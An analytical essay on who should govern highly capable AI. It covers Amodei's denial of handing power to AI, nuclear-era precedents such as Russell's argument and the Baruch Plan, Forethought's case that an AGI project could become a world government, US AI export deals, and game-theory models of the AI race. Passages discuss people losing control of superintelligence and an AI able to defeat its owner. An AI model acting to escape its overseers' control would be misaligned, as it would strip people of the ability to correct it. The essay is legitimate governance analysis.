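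Not everyone believed Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that support from Amodei's writing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements.

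Amodei's distinction is useful, but many separate tasks can add up to governing, so people could lose control without ever deciding to give it up. A city that lets AI drive its buses can hire drivers again, but a government that let AI run its budget, police and intelligence services for ten years might have nobody left who could do the work or judge whether the AI was doing it well. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

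Calls for "human control" also leave open which humans should have it, so a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI would satisfy them. A government that claimed to have handed a decision to a neutral AI might really have handed it to whoever trained the AI. Amodei's demand for democratic processes addresses this problem better, though a company can't guarantee that the government buying its AI will respect those processes.

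On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become compared with people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level of capability. Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Its effect depends largely on who sets the limits and who can refuse a developer permission to continue. Mowshowitz doubts that any AI company has a stable plan for keeping people in charge, and thinks the only good alternative is not to build superintelligence at all.

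Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. It would have a better claim to speak for the public than a company's board. But it would have no police or army of its own, so it would depend on officials willing to enforce its decisions against their own government.

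## Could one power use its lead to govern other countries?

People in other countries would have even less say over a national AI project than its own citizens, since they can't vote out the government that runs it. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. During that time, some serious people argued that the United States should use its nuclear weapons to reorganise the world.

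### Russell's argument for forcing a peace

The philosopher Bertrand Russell began *The Atomic Bomb* (1945), a newspaper article, three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and learned about Nagasaki while he was writing it. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Other countries will start building atomic bombs before long.
2. A war in which both sides use them will wipe out all large cities and end civilisation.
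3. War will end only if an international authority has the sole power to make the bombs and guards the world's uranium with its own forces.
4. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union will agree to this.

That left a possibility Russell called "less Utopian and less desirable". The United States could use its temporary superiority to make every other country disarm, except those willing to join a close military alliance with it and share their military secrets. Russell thought one or two short wars might be necessary. He preferred this to the end of civilisation, but he expected the United States to reject it out of respect for international justice.

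Russell made versions of this argument for several years, and people still disagree about what he was asking for. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, heard him speak at Westminster School in 1948 and remembered him calling for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell only wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. Perkins (1994) makes a similar distinction but still counts the threat as conditional advocacy of preventive war.

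A threat leaves the other side a choice, but it works only if the country making it is ready to carry it out. Russell wrote in October 1945 that a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find".

Others at the time doubted that threats would work. The American diplomat George Kennan warned that threats could put the Soviet government in a position where yielding would do it too much harm. The Spectator (1947) argued that other countries might not believe the threat, because a peaceful power would have scruples about using such a terrible weapon. Albert Einstein wanted to invite the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it refused, to start without it and keep trying to bring it in. Blitz thinks Einstein's plan would have failed because it put off dealing with the main obstacle.

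The monopoly gave the United States less power than Russell supposed. The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946, and the Soviet army was much larger than the Western forces in Europe. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, even though it had no atomic bomb. The Americans and British flew in supplies, and the blockade lasted almost a year.

### The Baruch Plan

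The United States did try to create an international authority by agreement. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its proposal to a new United Nations commission. As Baruch (1946) set it out in *The Baruch Plan*, an International Atomic Development Authority would:

- own or manage every dangerous activity, including the production of material for bombs
- license and inspect all other atomic work
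- have the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that it always knew enough to recognise cheating
- spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

Exclusive control made inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors wouldn't have to work out what anyone else's plant was for, because having one would break the rules.

Two of the plan's conditions mattered a great deal to the Soviet Union. The first was that violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The second was that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working.

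Baruch based his plan on an earlier American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, but its automatic punishment went much further than they had recommended (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reports that his speech won warm public approval but that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Andrei Gromyko rejected the plan for the Soviet Union on 24 July. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, explains that the new body would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council, and that the United States could count on the majority. Moscow objected just as much to the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the Americans still had their bombs. If the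 plan then collapsed, American scientists would know how to build more bombs, while Soviet scientists would not. Gromyko wanted countries to ban the bomb and destroy their stocks first, and work out inspections later.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even with fairer terms. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin already had a bomb programme. The plan's wording made it easy to refuse, but it probably wasn't the only reason the plan failed.

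### A monopoly at home, and an ally shut out

While the talks went on, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave a new civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it, and allowed private companies to take part only as contractors or licensees. It also restricted sharing atomic information with other countries.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear weapons research, although British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that their countries would keep cooperating. Most members of Congress didn't know about that agreement. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. The United States therefore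 lost some goodwill without keeping its ally from getting the weapon. A country that helps to build another country's AI today would be unwise to rely on a private understanding between two leaders.

### How AI differs from the bomb

The Baruch Plan depended on controlling uranium, which comes from mines that a government can guard. An unauthorised data centre would be much harder to recognise than an unauthorised enrichment plant would have been in 1946, when nobody ran one for ordinary business. Data centres are common and legal, and the same chips can train a dangerous model or recommend films. A state could also lose its monopoly on a model in an afternoon if someone copied the weights.

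AI gives the state that controls it a gentler kind of power than nuclear weapons gave the United States, because other countries can use AI in nearly every business and ministry. That state can offer them access, wait until they depend on it, and then threaten to withdraw it. The United States could use nuclear weapons to threaten other countries or promise them protection, but there was little those countries could use the weapons for themselves.

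The American government already owned the bomb in 1946, so the Act mostly settled which part of the government would control it. Today's best models, by contrast, belong to private companies. Until a government takes them over, other countries can bargain with several sellers, although the export ban of June 2026 suggests this may not help much if Washington objects.

The United States had four years to decide what to do with its nuclear monopoly, but the leader in an intelligence explosion might have to make comparable decisions in a few weeks or months.

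American restraint in the 1940s isn't very good evidence of how a country would behave with a large lead in AI. The United States couldn't govern other countries with the atomic bomb alone, and occupying Japan took several hundred thousand soldiers and the cooperation of Japanese officials. Highly capable AI might do much of the work of an occupation. If it could also disarm a rival without bloodshed, the scruples that The Spectator described would be weaker.

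### From an AI project to a world government

Forethought argues in *AGI and World Government* that the first project to build AGI could end up governing the world, even if nobody set out to do this:

1. Somebody has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows. The obvious answer is the project's governing board, which would then control its AI and probably any AI that this AI built.
2. If there is a large enough intelligence explosion, the AGI soon leads to superintelligence.
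3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, unless others quickly stop it.
4. From then on, the project determines what happens to everyone else. It could give power back, for example by publishing its model, but only if it chose to.

The first step assumes that people can make AI follow instructions. The third requires fast, sustained progress that depends little on outsiders. Forethought says only that the evidence can't rule this out, and also describes a future in which competitors soon catch up and governments adjust.

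The fourth step matters most to other countries because it doesn't require any wish to rule. Even if a project with that much power did nothing, it would still be deciding who got the technology and which wars to allow. It would in effect be a singleton, whether or not it called itself a government.

### What kind of project would be best?

If one power might use its lead to govern other countries, the project's internal rules could become something like a world constitution. Forethought draws several tentative conclusions, which other considerations could outweigh.

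Forethought would rather have a government lead the project than a company, because democracies have experience restraining political power. Company boards exist for other purposes, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. Forethought also expects a government to take over a private project eventually, but in a hurry and without partners.

One proposal is to involve several governments, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist. But a coalition that protects its members from each other would also be harder for outsiders to stop. It could include the entire chip supply chain, so nobody outside could threaten to withhold parts, and it would have more military force than any one member.

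Forethought would limit membership to democracies, partly because it doubts the United States would give up enough power for a global arrangement. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was much lower but still 31%.

Forethought proposes weighting each member country's votes by its size and then freezing the weights. If votes changed with population, a country could take control by creating millions of digital citizens, or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise children. Giving every country one vote would give an Icelander more than 800 times the voting power of an American. Forethought admits that the frozen weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

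Finally, the arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. People would know more by then and could use AI to help them design something better. But the strongest member might no longer need the others by that date. It would be safer to renegotiate before AI reaches a set level of capability, though the members would have to agree on how to measure capability.

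### Does leaving out most of humanity matter so little?

Forethought argues for a coalition of democracies partly by comparing how many people different systems represent. Moving from a single ruler to a system that represents 100 million people increases that number by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people adds only about one more. On this view, avoiding a dictator matters much more than including everyone.

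The two halves of the comparison use different starting points. Going from 100 million people to 8 billion is a factor of 80, or 1.9 orders of magnitude. The second gain is close to one order of magnitude only if the coalition is much larger than 100 million. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia together have about 1.1 billion people. For that group, the first gain is nine orders of magnitude and the second is a little less than one, so Forethought's conclusion still holds after the correction.

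A bigger question is why anyone should count in orders of magnitude. Few people would accept that replacing a dictator with a junta of ten generals is worth as much as extending representation from 800 million people to 8 billion, as this scale implies.

Forethought justifies the scale by appealing to moral diversity, meaning the range of values that are considered. Each additional person plausibly adds less to this range than the one before. But if so, who the people are matters more than how many there are. A thousand people chosen at random from around the world would score only three on this scale, yet their values would probably vary more than those of 100 million people from a few rich democracies.

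People also use their votes to protect their own interests, so diversity isn't the only reason to give them a vote. If 100 million people have a say, the other 7.9 billion must hope those voters care about them. The calculation is a good argument against letting one person rule, but it is weak evidence that the excluded billions would lose only a little.

### Three ways to lead other countries

| | Rule by one power | Alliance led by one power | Shared ownership |
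|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents? | At most, the leader's own voters | Allied governments, when they join | Member governments, and again when they renegotiate |
| Who benefits? | The leader, and others if it chooses | Mainly members, according to what they contribute | Members, and outsiders who buy the service |
| Who can leave? | Nobody, once the lead is decisive | Allies, but probably without the model | Members, if they have an alternative |
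| What would outsiders do? | Submit, steal the model or sabotage it | Race, bargain or ask to join | Buy access or build a rival |

#### Rule by one power

Russell's second plan is the clearest example of rule by one power. Its supporters can argue that it might work quickly and that peace is worth a great deal. But the people living under it would have no way to remove a bad ruler, and rivals who expected it would have strong reason to act first. Even the favoured allies would depend on the leader's goodwill.

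#### An alliance with a leader

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support for its strategy. Amodei hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually find it better to accept this bargain than to keep competing.

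This is a milder version of Russell's plan, with more reward and less threat. Other countries would consent, which is better than being conquered, but they would not be choosing freely, because refusing would leave them poor and facing a much stronger military power.

By 2026, Amodei had become more worried about the democracies themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he still wanted them to have the strongest AI and to keep chips from China, but he argued that they shouldn't use AI for defence in ways that made them more like their autocratic rivals. He wanted firm limits on mass surveillance and propaganda at home. Those limits wouldn't necessarily protect people abroad. The surveillance limit in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for instance, covers only Americans, so citizens of allied countries would need a separate guarantee.

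Belfield has a more detailed plan for an alliance, modelled on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost. Partners belonged to one of three tiers, depending partly on what they paid, and their tier affected how much technology they received and how soon. In the AI version, the United States would make the final decisions and guard the data centres, which would be on its soil.

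Allies would have some bargaining power because they could start a project without the United States. Belfield imagines one that combines Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He admits this is a poor second choice for them, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China.

An ally that left the American project could stop supplying parts, but it would leave the data centres and probably the model weights behind. The leader can also expel a partner, as the United States did in 2019 when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system. Turkey had already paid more than $1 billion towards the aircraft. Partners in an AI project could protect themselves better by keeping a working copy of the model at home, though each copy would be another target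 for thieves.

Belfield thinks a rival that couldn't win the race would have three options: accept American dominance, make a deal, or threaten escalating pressure such as cyberattacks or a blockade. He thinks a rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from an alliance, because the United States would find it hard to persuade its allies to join one in secret. He also expects a deal with an alliance to be easier, because a joint project would have to produce evidence for its members, such as risk assessments before training runs, and could show rivals an edited version. But allies can prevent a surprise attack only if they can see what happens inside the data centres. If they are just notified and consulted, the United States might be able to act first and tell them afterwards.

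#### Shared ownership

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network, shows that a country with a large technical lead can accept shared ownership. The American member, the company Comsat, at first held about 61% of the shares and managed the system. The founding agreement was explicitly temporary. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973, under which each member's share depended on how much it used the network, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Countries that didn't join could still use the satellites.

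The United States gave up its majority partly because it needed the others. A telephone network is little use without people to call, and foreign governments controlled the networks at the other end. An AI project might not need foreign partners in the same way, so the comparison is most useful for the period before the leader's advantage becomes decisive, when it still wants money, chips or customers from other countries.

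Even then the United States kept some control from outside the organisation. When France and West Germany built the Symphonie communications satellite, the United States would launch it only for experiments, which kept it from competing with Intelsat. That restriction helped persuade Europe to develop its own rocket, Ariane. The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik did no great harm, but a second AI project could restart the race, so an AI version of Intelsat would have to choose between tolerating rivals and suppressing them.

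### Influence through exports

The United States uses AI to influence other countries today, though it doesn't rule them through it. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, says the United States must ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The order created a programme to help groups of companies sell complete packages abroad, from chips and data centres to models and finished applications. Federal agencies can support a sale with loans, investment and insurance. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* notes that the deals have to meet security requirements and standards that the United States approves.

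IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that companies submitted about three times as many applications as the government had expected. In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that the government will review their export licences faster. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering a complete package. The programme sells ordinary current AI, but now calls it "SI", for "Super Intelligence", because another executive order changed the official term.

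Under the deal described in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce agrees to allow up to 300,000 advanced chips into Qatar through 2028. Qatar's national AI company can have up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The department will monitor who can enter the sites, who can use the chips remotely and whether the operators check their customers. Qatar gets far more computing power than it could otherwise obtain, but American companies will run as much as two-thirds of it.

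A week earlier the government had tightened its control over countries without such a deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on. American companies in those five countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips.

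A Malaysian company may therefore need the US government's permission to rent its own computers to a Chinese company. This resembles an imperial regime in that one country sets terms for how others may use AI. But the rule doesn't cover what Malaysia builds for itself. Malaysia can use Chinese open-weight models and, in principle, buy Chinese chips, though they might be slower or hard to get.

Washington will gain more influence if buyers come to depend on regular deliveries of new chips, or on models that it can cut off as suddenly as it did in June 2026.

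So far, though, the programme may be falling short of its stated goal. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to run it as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Such deals give the government little new leverage.

### What about other countries' right to govern themselves?

The main objection to one power governing others is that people have a right to govern themselves, even if someone else would do it better. Colonial powers often said they ruled for the good of their subjects. The United Nations rejected that argument in 1960, when it declared that a people's supposed lack of preparation was no reason to delay independence. Having more advanced AI doesn't give a country a better claim to rule others, just as having a more advanced economy didn't.

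The objection applies to kind leaders as well as cruel ones. Pettit argues that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, if a country's hospitals and schools ran on foreign AI that the owner could switch off at will, its government would have to consider the owner's wishes before every important decision, and the country could lose much of its independence even if the owner never gave an order.

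The best reply is that self-government has never included a right to endanger everyone else. If a badly built AI in one country could kill people in all the others, those people have a stake in how it is built but no vote there. Baruch argued similarly about atomic energy in 1946, saying that anything that menaces the peace of the world "concerns each and all of us". Countries already accept such limits. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and lets inspectors check.

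I would put too much weight on that reply if it justified whatever the leader wanted.

The danger that AI work poses to other countries supports limits on that work, but not control over a country's schools, taxes or elections. The same argument applies to the leading country, whose AI is probably the most dangerous. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is weakest at limiting the most powerful countries. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and more than fifty years later all five still have them. India refused to join what it considered an unequal bargain, and tested a bomb in 1974.

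Other countries would have more reason to consent to an AI agreement if, from the first day, inspectors could visit the leading country's data centres as well as everyone else's. In 1946 the United States offered to follow the nuclear rules it proposed, but it would have kept its bombs until every other country had complied.

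## Does a society that opts out end up worse placed?

A country that thinks nobody should hold this much power could decide not to build highly capable AI at all. The usual objection to opting out has two premises:

1. If we don't build it, others will.
2. Those who build it will gain power over those who don't.

Therefore opting out gives up our influence without preventing the danger.

People often go on to conclude that we should build highly capable AI ourselves. That conclusion also assumes that our joining in won't make the danger much worse. A new competitor can push the others to take more risks, or draw in a rival that would otherwise have waited.

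### Why competition favours powerful tools

The objection applies an older theory of history to AI. In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (1984) imagines several peaceful tribes living near each other until one turns to conquest. The aggressor may destroy a neighbour, absorb it, or drive it away and take its land, or the neighbour may defend itself by becoming more like the aggressor. The ways of power spread in all four cases, although only one tribe wanted them. In an extract on OpEdNews, Schmookler compares power to a disease that gradually infects every society in the system.

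Allan Dafoe makes a related argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. Dafoe traces this to military and economic competition. A society can use a technology however it likes, but if its choice leaves it much weaker or poorer than its rivals, it will eventually have to copy them or lose to them. He thinks this kind of claim fits many societies over centuries better than one society over a few years. Competition might therefore explain why someone will eventually build highly capable AI, but not why it would happen in 2028 rather than 2058. That difference matters to people who want time to make AI safe, because a delay is most of what they are asking for.

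There is some evidence that competition works this way. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined how states adopted technology over two hundred years. States adopted it faster when power was spread among more of them, which Milner and Solstad attribute to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. The pressure to adopt was therefore weaker in periods when a few states dominated.

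The theory fits AI less well in one respect. Competition favours tools that strengthen their users, but a society that builds an AI it can't control gains no power over its neighbours and may leave both itself and them worse off.

### What happened to societies that abstained?

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, required a licence to make guns and ordered few themselves. They kept some guns, and farmers used others against animals, so the popular story that Japan gave up the gun is exaggerated. But Japan largely stopped improving its guns, and it had more than two centuries of peace.

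In 1853 the United States sent four warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Within five years Japan had signed treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. Schmookler writes that for the societies of Asia, the confrontation with European power could "only be postponed, not canceled." Still, Japan had managed to postpone it for two centuries. After the treaties, Japan modernised very quickly, defeated Russia in 1905, and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Opting out had led to about fifty years of partial subordination.

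Japan was surrounded by ocean, had a government strong enough to disarm its own lords, and could buy modern weapons from foreigners once it wanted them. An ocean gives little protection against cyberattacks. Access to willing sellers may matter more, because a country that starts late can catch up only if it can buy or copy the technology.

Qing China is a weaker test of opting out, because the Qing dynasty had used cannon to conquer the country and never renounced guns. In 1793 the Qianlong emperor told a British envoy that China had no need of British manufactures, and over the next decades its weapons fell far behind. Britain won the war of 1839–42 with the help of steam-powered gunboats, took Hong Kong and forced China to open five ports. From the 1860s China bought and built modern weapons, including two German-made battleships bigger than any ship Japan had, but it still lost to Japan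 in 1895. Japan had reorganised its army, taxes and schools as well as buying weapons. The Chinese case therefore illustrates the danger of falling behind, and also that buying weapons may not be enough to catch up.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and had dismantled them by 1991, and nobody attacked it. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union. By 1996 it had sent them all to Russia, in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022. Moscow had kept the launch codes, and Ukraine would have struggled to take control of the warheads and maintain them. Still, it is reasonable for Ukrainians to regret the bargain, and for other governments to remember it. Most countries have opted out of nuclear weapons without suffering for it, but many of them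 are protected by an ally that has them.

The objection is weakest for biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme to develop them in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union. Both countries then joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The first premise was true, because the rival built the weapons anyway, but the United States didn't end up subordinate, because it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

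A society that opts out therefore ends up worse off if the technology is decisive, the society has no other protection, and rivals can act before it catches up. People who expect an intelligence explosion think all three could be true of AI.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and serve only to show how the parts of the argument fit together. A country with one rival is deciding whether to build highly capable AI.

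- A catastrophe would cost the country 100, and subordination to the rival would cost it 20.
- The chance of catastrophe is 10% if only the rival builds, and 15% if both race.
- If the country enters and there is no catastrophe, it wins half the time.
- The rival always builds if the country does. If the country stays out, the rival builds with probability *q*.
- The example leaves out any gains from winning.

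If the country stays out and the rival builds, there is a 10% chance of losing 100 and a 90% chance of losing 20. The expected loss from staying out is therefore (10 + 18)*q*, or 28*q*. The expected loss from entering is 23.5, made up of 15 from the risk of catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.5 × 20 = 8.5 from the risk of losing the race. Entering is better only if 28*q* is more than 23.5, which happens when *q* is above about 84%.

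| Assumptions | Cost of staying out | Cost of entering | Enter if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 28*q* | 23.5 | 84% |
| Subordination costs 10 | 19*q* | 19.25 | Never |
| Subordination costs 100, as much as catastrophe | 100*q* | 57.5 | 58% |
| A race raises the chance of catastrophe to 20% | 28*q* | 28 | Never |
| Winning brings a gain of 20 | 28*q* | 15 | 54% |

The argument for entering depends mostly on its first premise, that others will build it anyway, and it isn't enough to say that the rival might build. If *q*, the probability that the rival builds anyway, is 100%, entering reduces the country's expected loss by 4.5. If *q* is 50%, entering increases that loss by 9.5, because the country has helped to start a race that might not have happened.

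The second premise matters too, because if subordination is less than about a tenth as bad as catastrophe, staying out is better even when the rival is certain to build. Schmookler himself thought that conquests among modern societies changed the culture of the conquered rather little, citing the Soviet Union's European satellites. Those countries were free five years after his book came out. A ruler with highly capable AI might be much harder to remove, and the harm from subordination could then be far above 20.

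A government can also try to reduce the cost of subordination. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is intended neither to win the race nor to slow it. In the example, defences that cut the cost of subordination from 20 to 10 would make staying out the better choice at any *q*.

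### Would the rival build it anyway?

For the United States, the rival is China. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell fairly advanced chips to China under certain conditions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes that story.

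The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, takes the opposite view. It points to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who announced a plan for reaching superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. In its view a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

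Rendall and colleagues' evidence mostly concerns what the Chinese government wants, and Chinese companies are clearly improving their models whatever it wants. But they also learn from American companies. They can see which approaches worked and train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. If the American companies stopped, the Chinese ones would probably slow down too, at least for a few years. So *q* is lower for the United States than it looks from the current race, in which both sides are moving. But it could rise suddenly if Beijing decided it had a chance to take the lead.

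The argument that others will build AI anyway is much stronger for a single company than for a society, because several of the company's competitors are only months behind. But its government can make that argument false domestically by binding all the companies there to the same rules at once.

### The Manhattan trap

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states are rational and know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions and argue that they imply a race would be extremely dangerous.

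A rival that expects an AI project to cost it its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that danger. China might not understand what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. The United States might keep its project secret, but that is unlikely for something so large. Or China might expect to win, but then the race is so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

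If these assumptions hold, people are also more likely to lose control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, because rivals could keep up or intervene if progress were gradual. Methods of control are most likely to fail when progress is that fast, and an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. Even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, and they could use it to end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

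Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think states face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Each side wants to hold back if the other will, and races only because it fears that the other won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. In their illustration of the trust dilemma, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

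Suppose one state thinks the other will hold back with probability *t*. For the first state, holding back is worth 10*t* and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), which simplifies to 1 + *t*. It should hold back if *t* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even quite imperfect inspections could be enough.

The result depends heavily on the 2. If racing alone were worth 9, each state would need to be more than 50% sure of the other, and if it were worth more than 10, both would race. Several other models agree that what matters is how the danger compares with the prize:

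- Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare the expected gain from hurrying with the cost that hurrying imposes on everyone. If hurrying alone raises a state's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and being first is worth 60 more than being second, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. Mutual restraint is stable only if the shared cost is more than 12.
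- A LessWrong post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), calculates how likely catastrophe must be before racing alone becomes unattractive. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the answer is 10%.
- Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks which build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, could make cooperation attractive.

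Roussel and colleagues add the possibility that one state is ahead. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible, then under their formulas two equally capable states race when catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Above that range, each pauses whatever the other does.

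In another case, one state leads, with an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses, the follower races, and the leader's chance of winning falls to 62%. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It supports the case for racing, because a responsible leader's pause gives a less responsible follower an opportunity. But the model's assumptions about pausing are rather generous. One side still wins, at no risk, so "pausing" is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to giving the technology up.

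Supporters of a race can also answer Katzke and Futerman by dropping the assumption of a decisive advantage and arguing that a large economic and military lead is worth having anyway. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, so their argument doesn't apply to this position. But if the winner gains only such a lead, a society loses less by opting out, which weakens the second premise.

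Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence. The 20% is far below the 58% in the table above because their example leaves out the chance that the United States enters the race and loses.

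A harder objection is that deterrence may not work for AI. In the LessWrong post, the commentator Hunter Ash argues that it doesn't, because building AI and using it are the same act. A country attacked with nuclear weapons can fire back, but a country that learns its rival has switched on a superintelligence can't build its own in response. Aschenbrenner likewise thinks any agreement would be unstable, because a few months of cheating could be decisive. A country that held back while its rival didn't would be much worse off, and leaders who fear this will want much more than an 11% chance of good faith.

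All these models also depend on what leaders believe. A leader who thinks the risk is tiny faces a prisoner's dilemma, even if the experts around him see a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues see signs since 2023 that governments take the danger more seriously, including Biden's executive order and the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit. Some of this progress has since been reversed. Trump, for example, revoked Biden's order.

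### Can a country wait and copy?

A society that opts out of building highly capable AI may still be able to use it. Followers have recently trailed the best models by months, often while spending a small fraction as much. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that being second might be better than being first, since a follower can benefit from the leader's work. On this view, a country could let others take the risks of development, then adopt whatever worked.

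History gives this strategy some support. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe expect technologies with very wide uses, such as electricity, to have broad but delayed military effects that come largely through the civilian economy. A country with many good engineers and factories ready to use such a technology can do well without having invented it. The United States and Germany got more out of electricity than most countries partly because they trained so many people to work with it.

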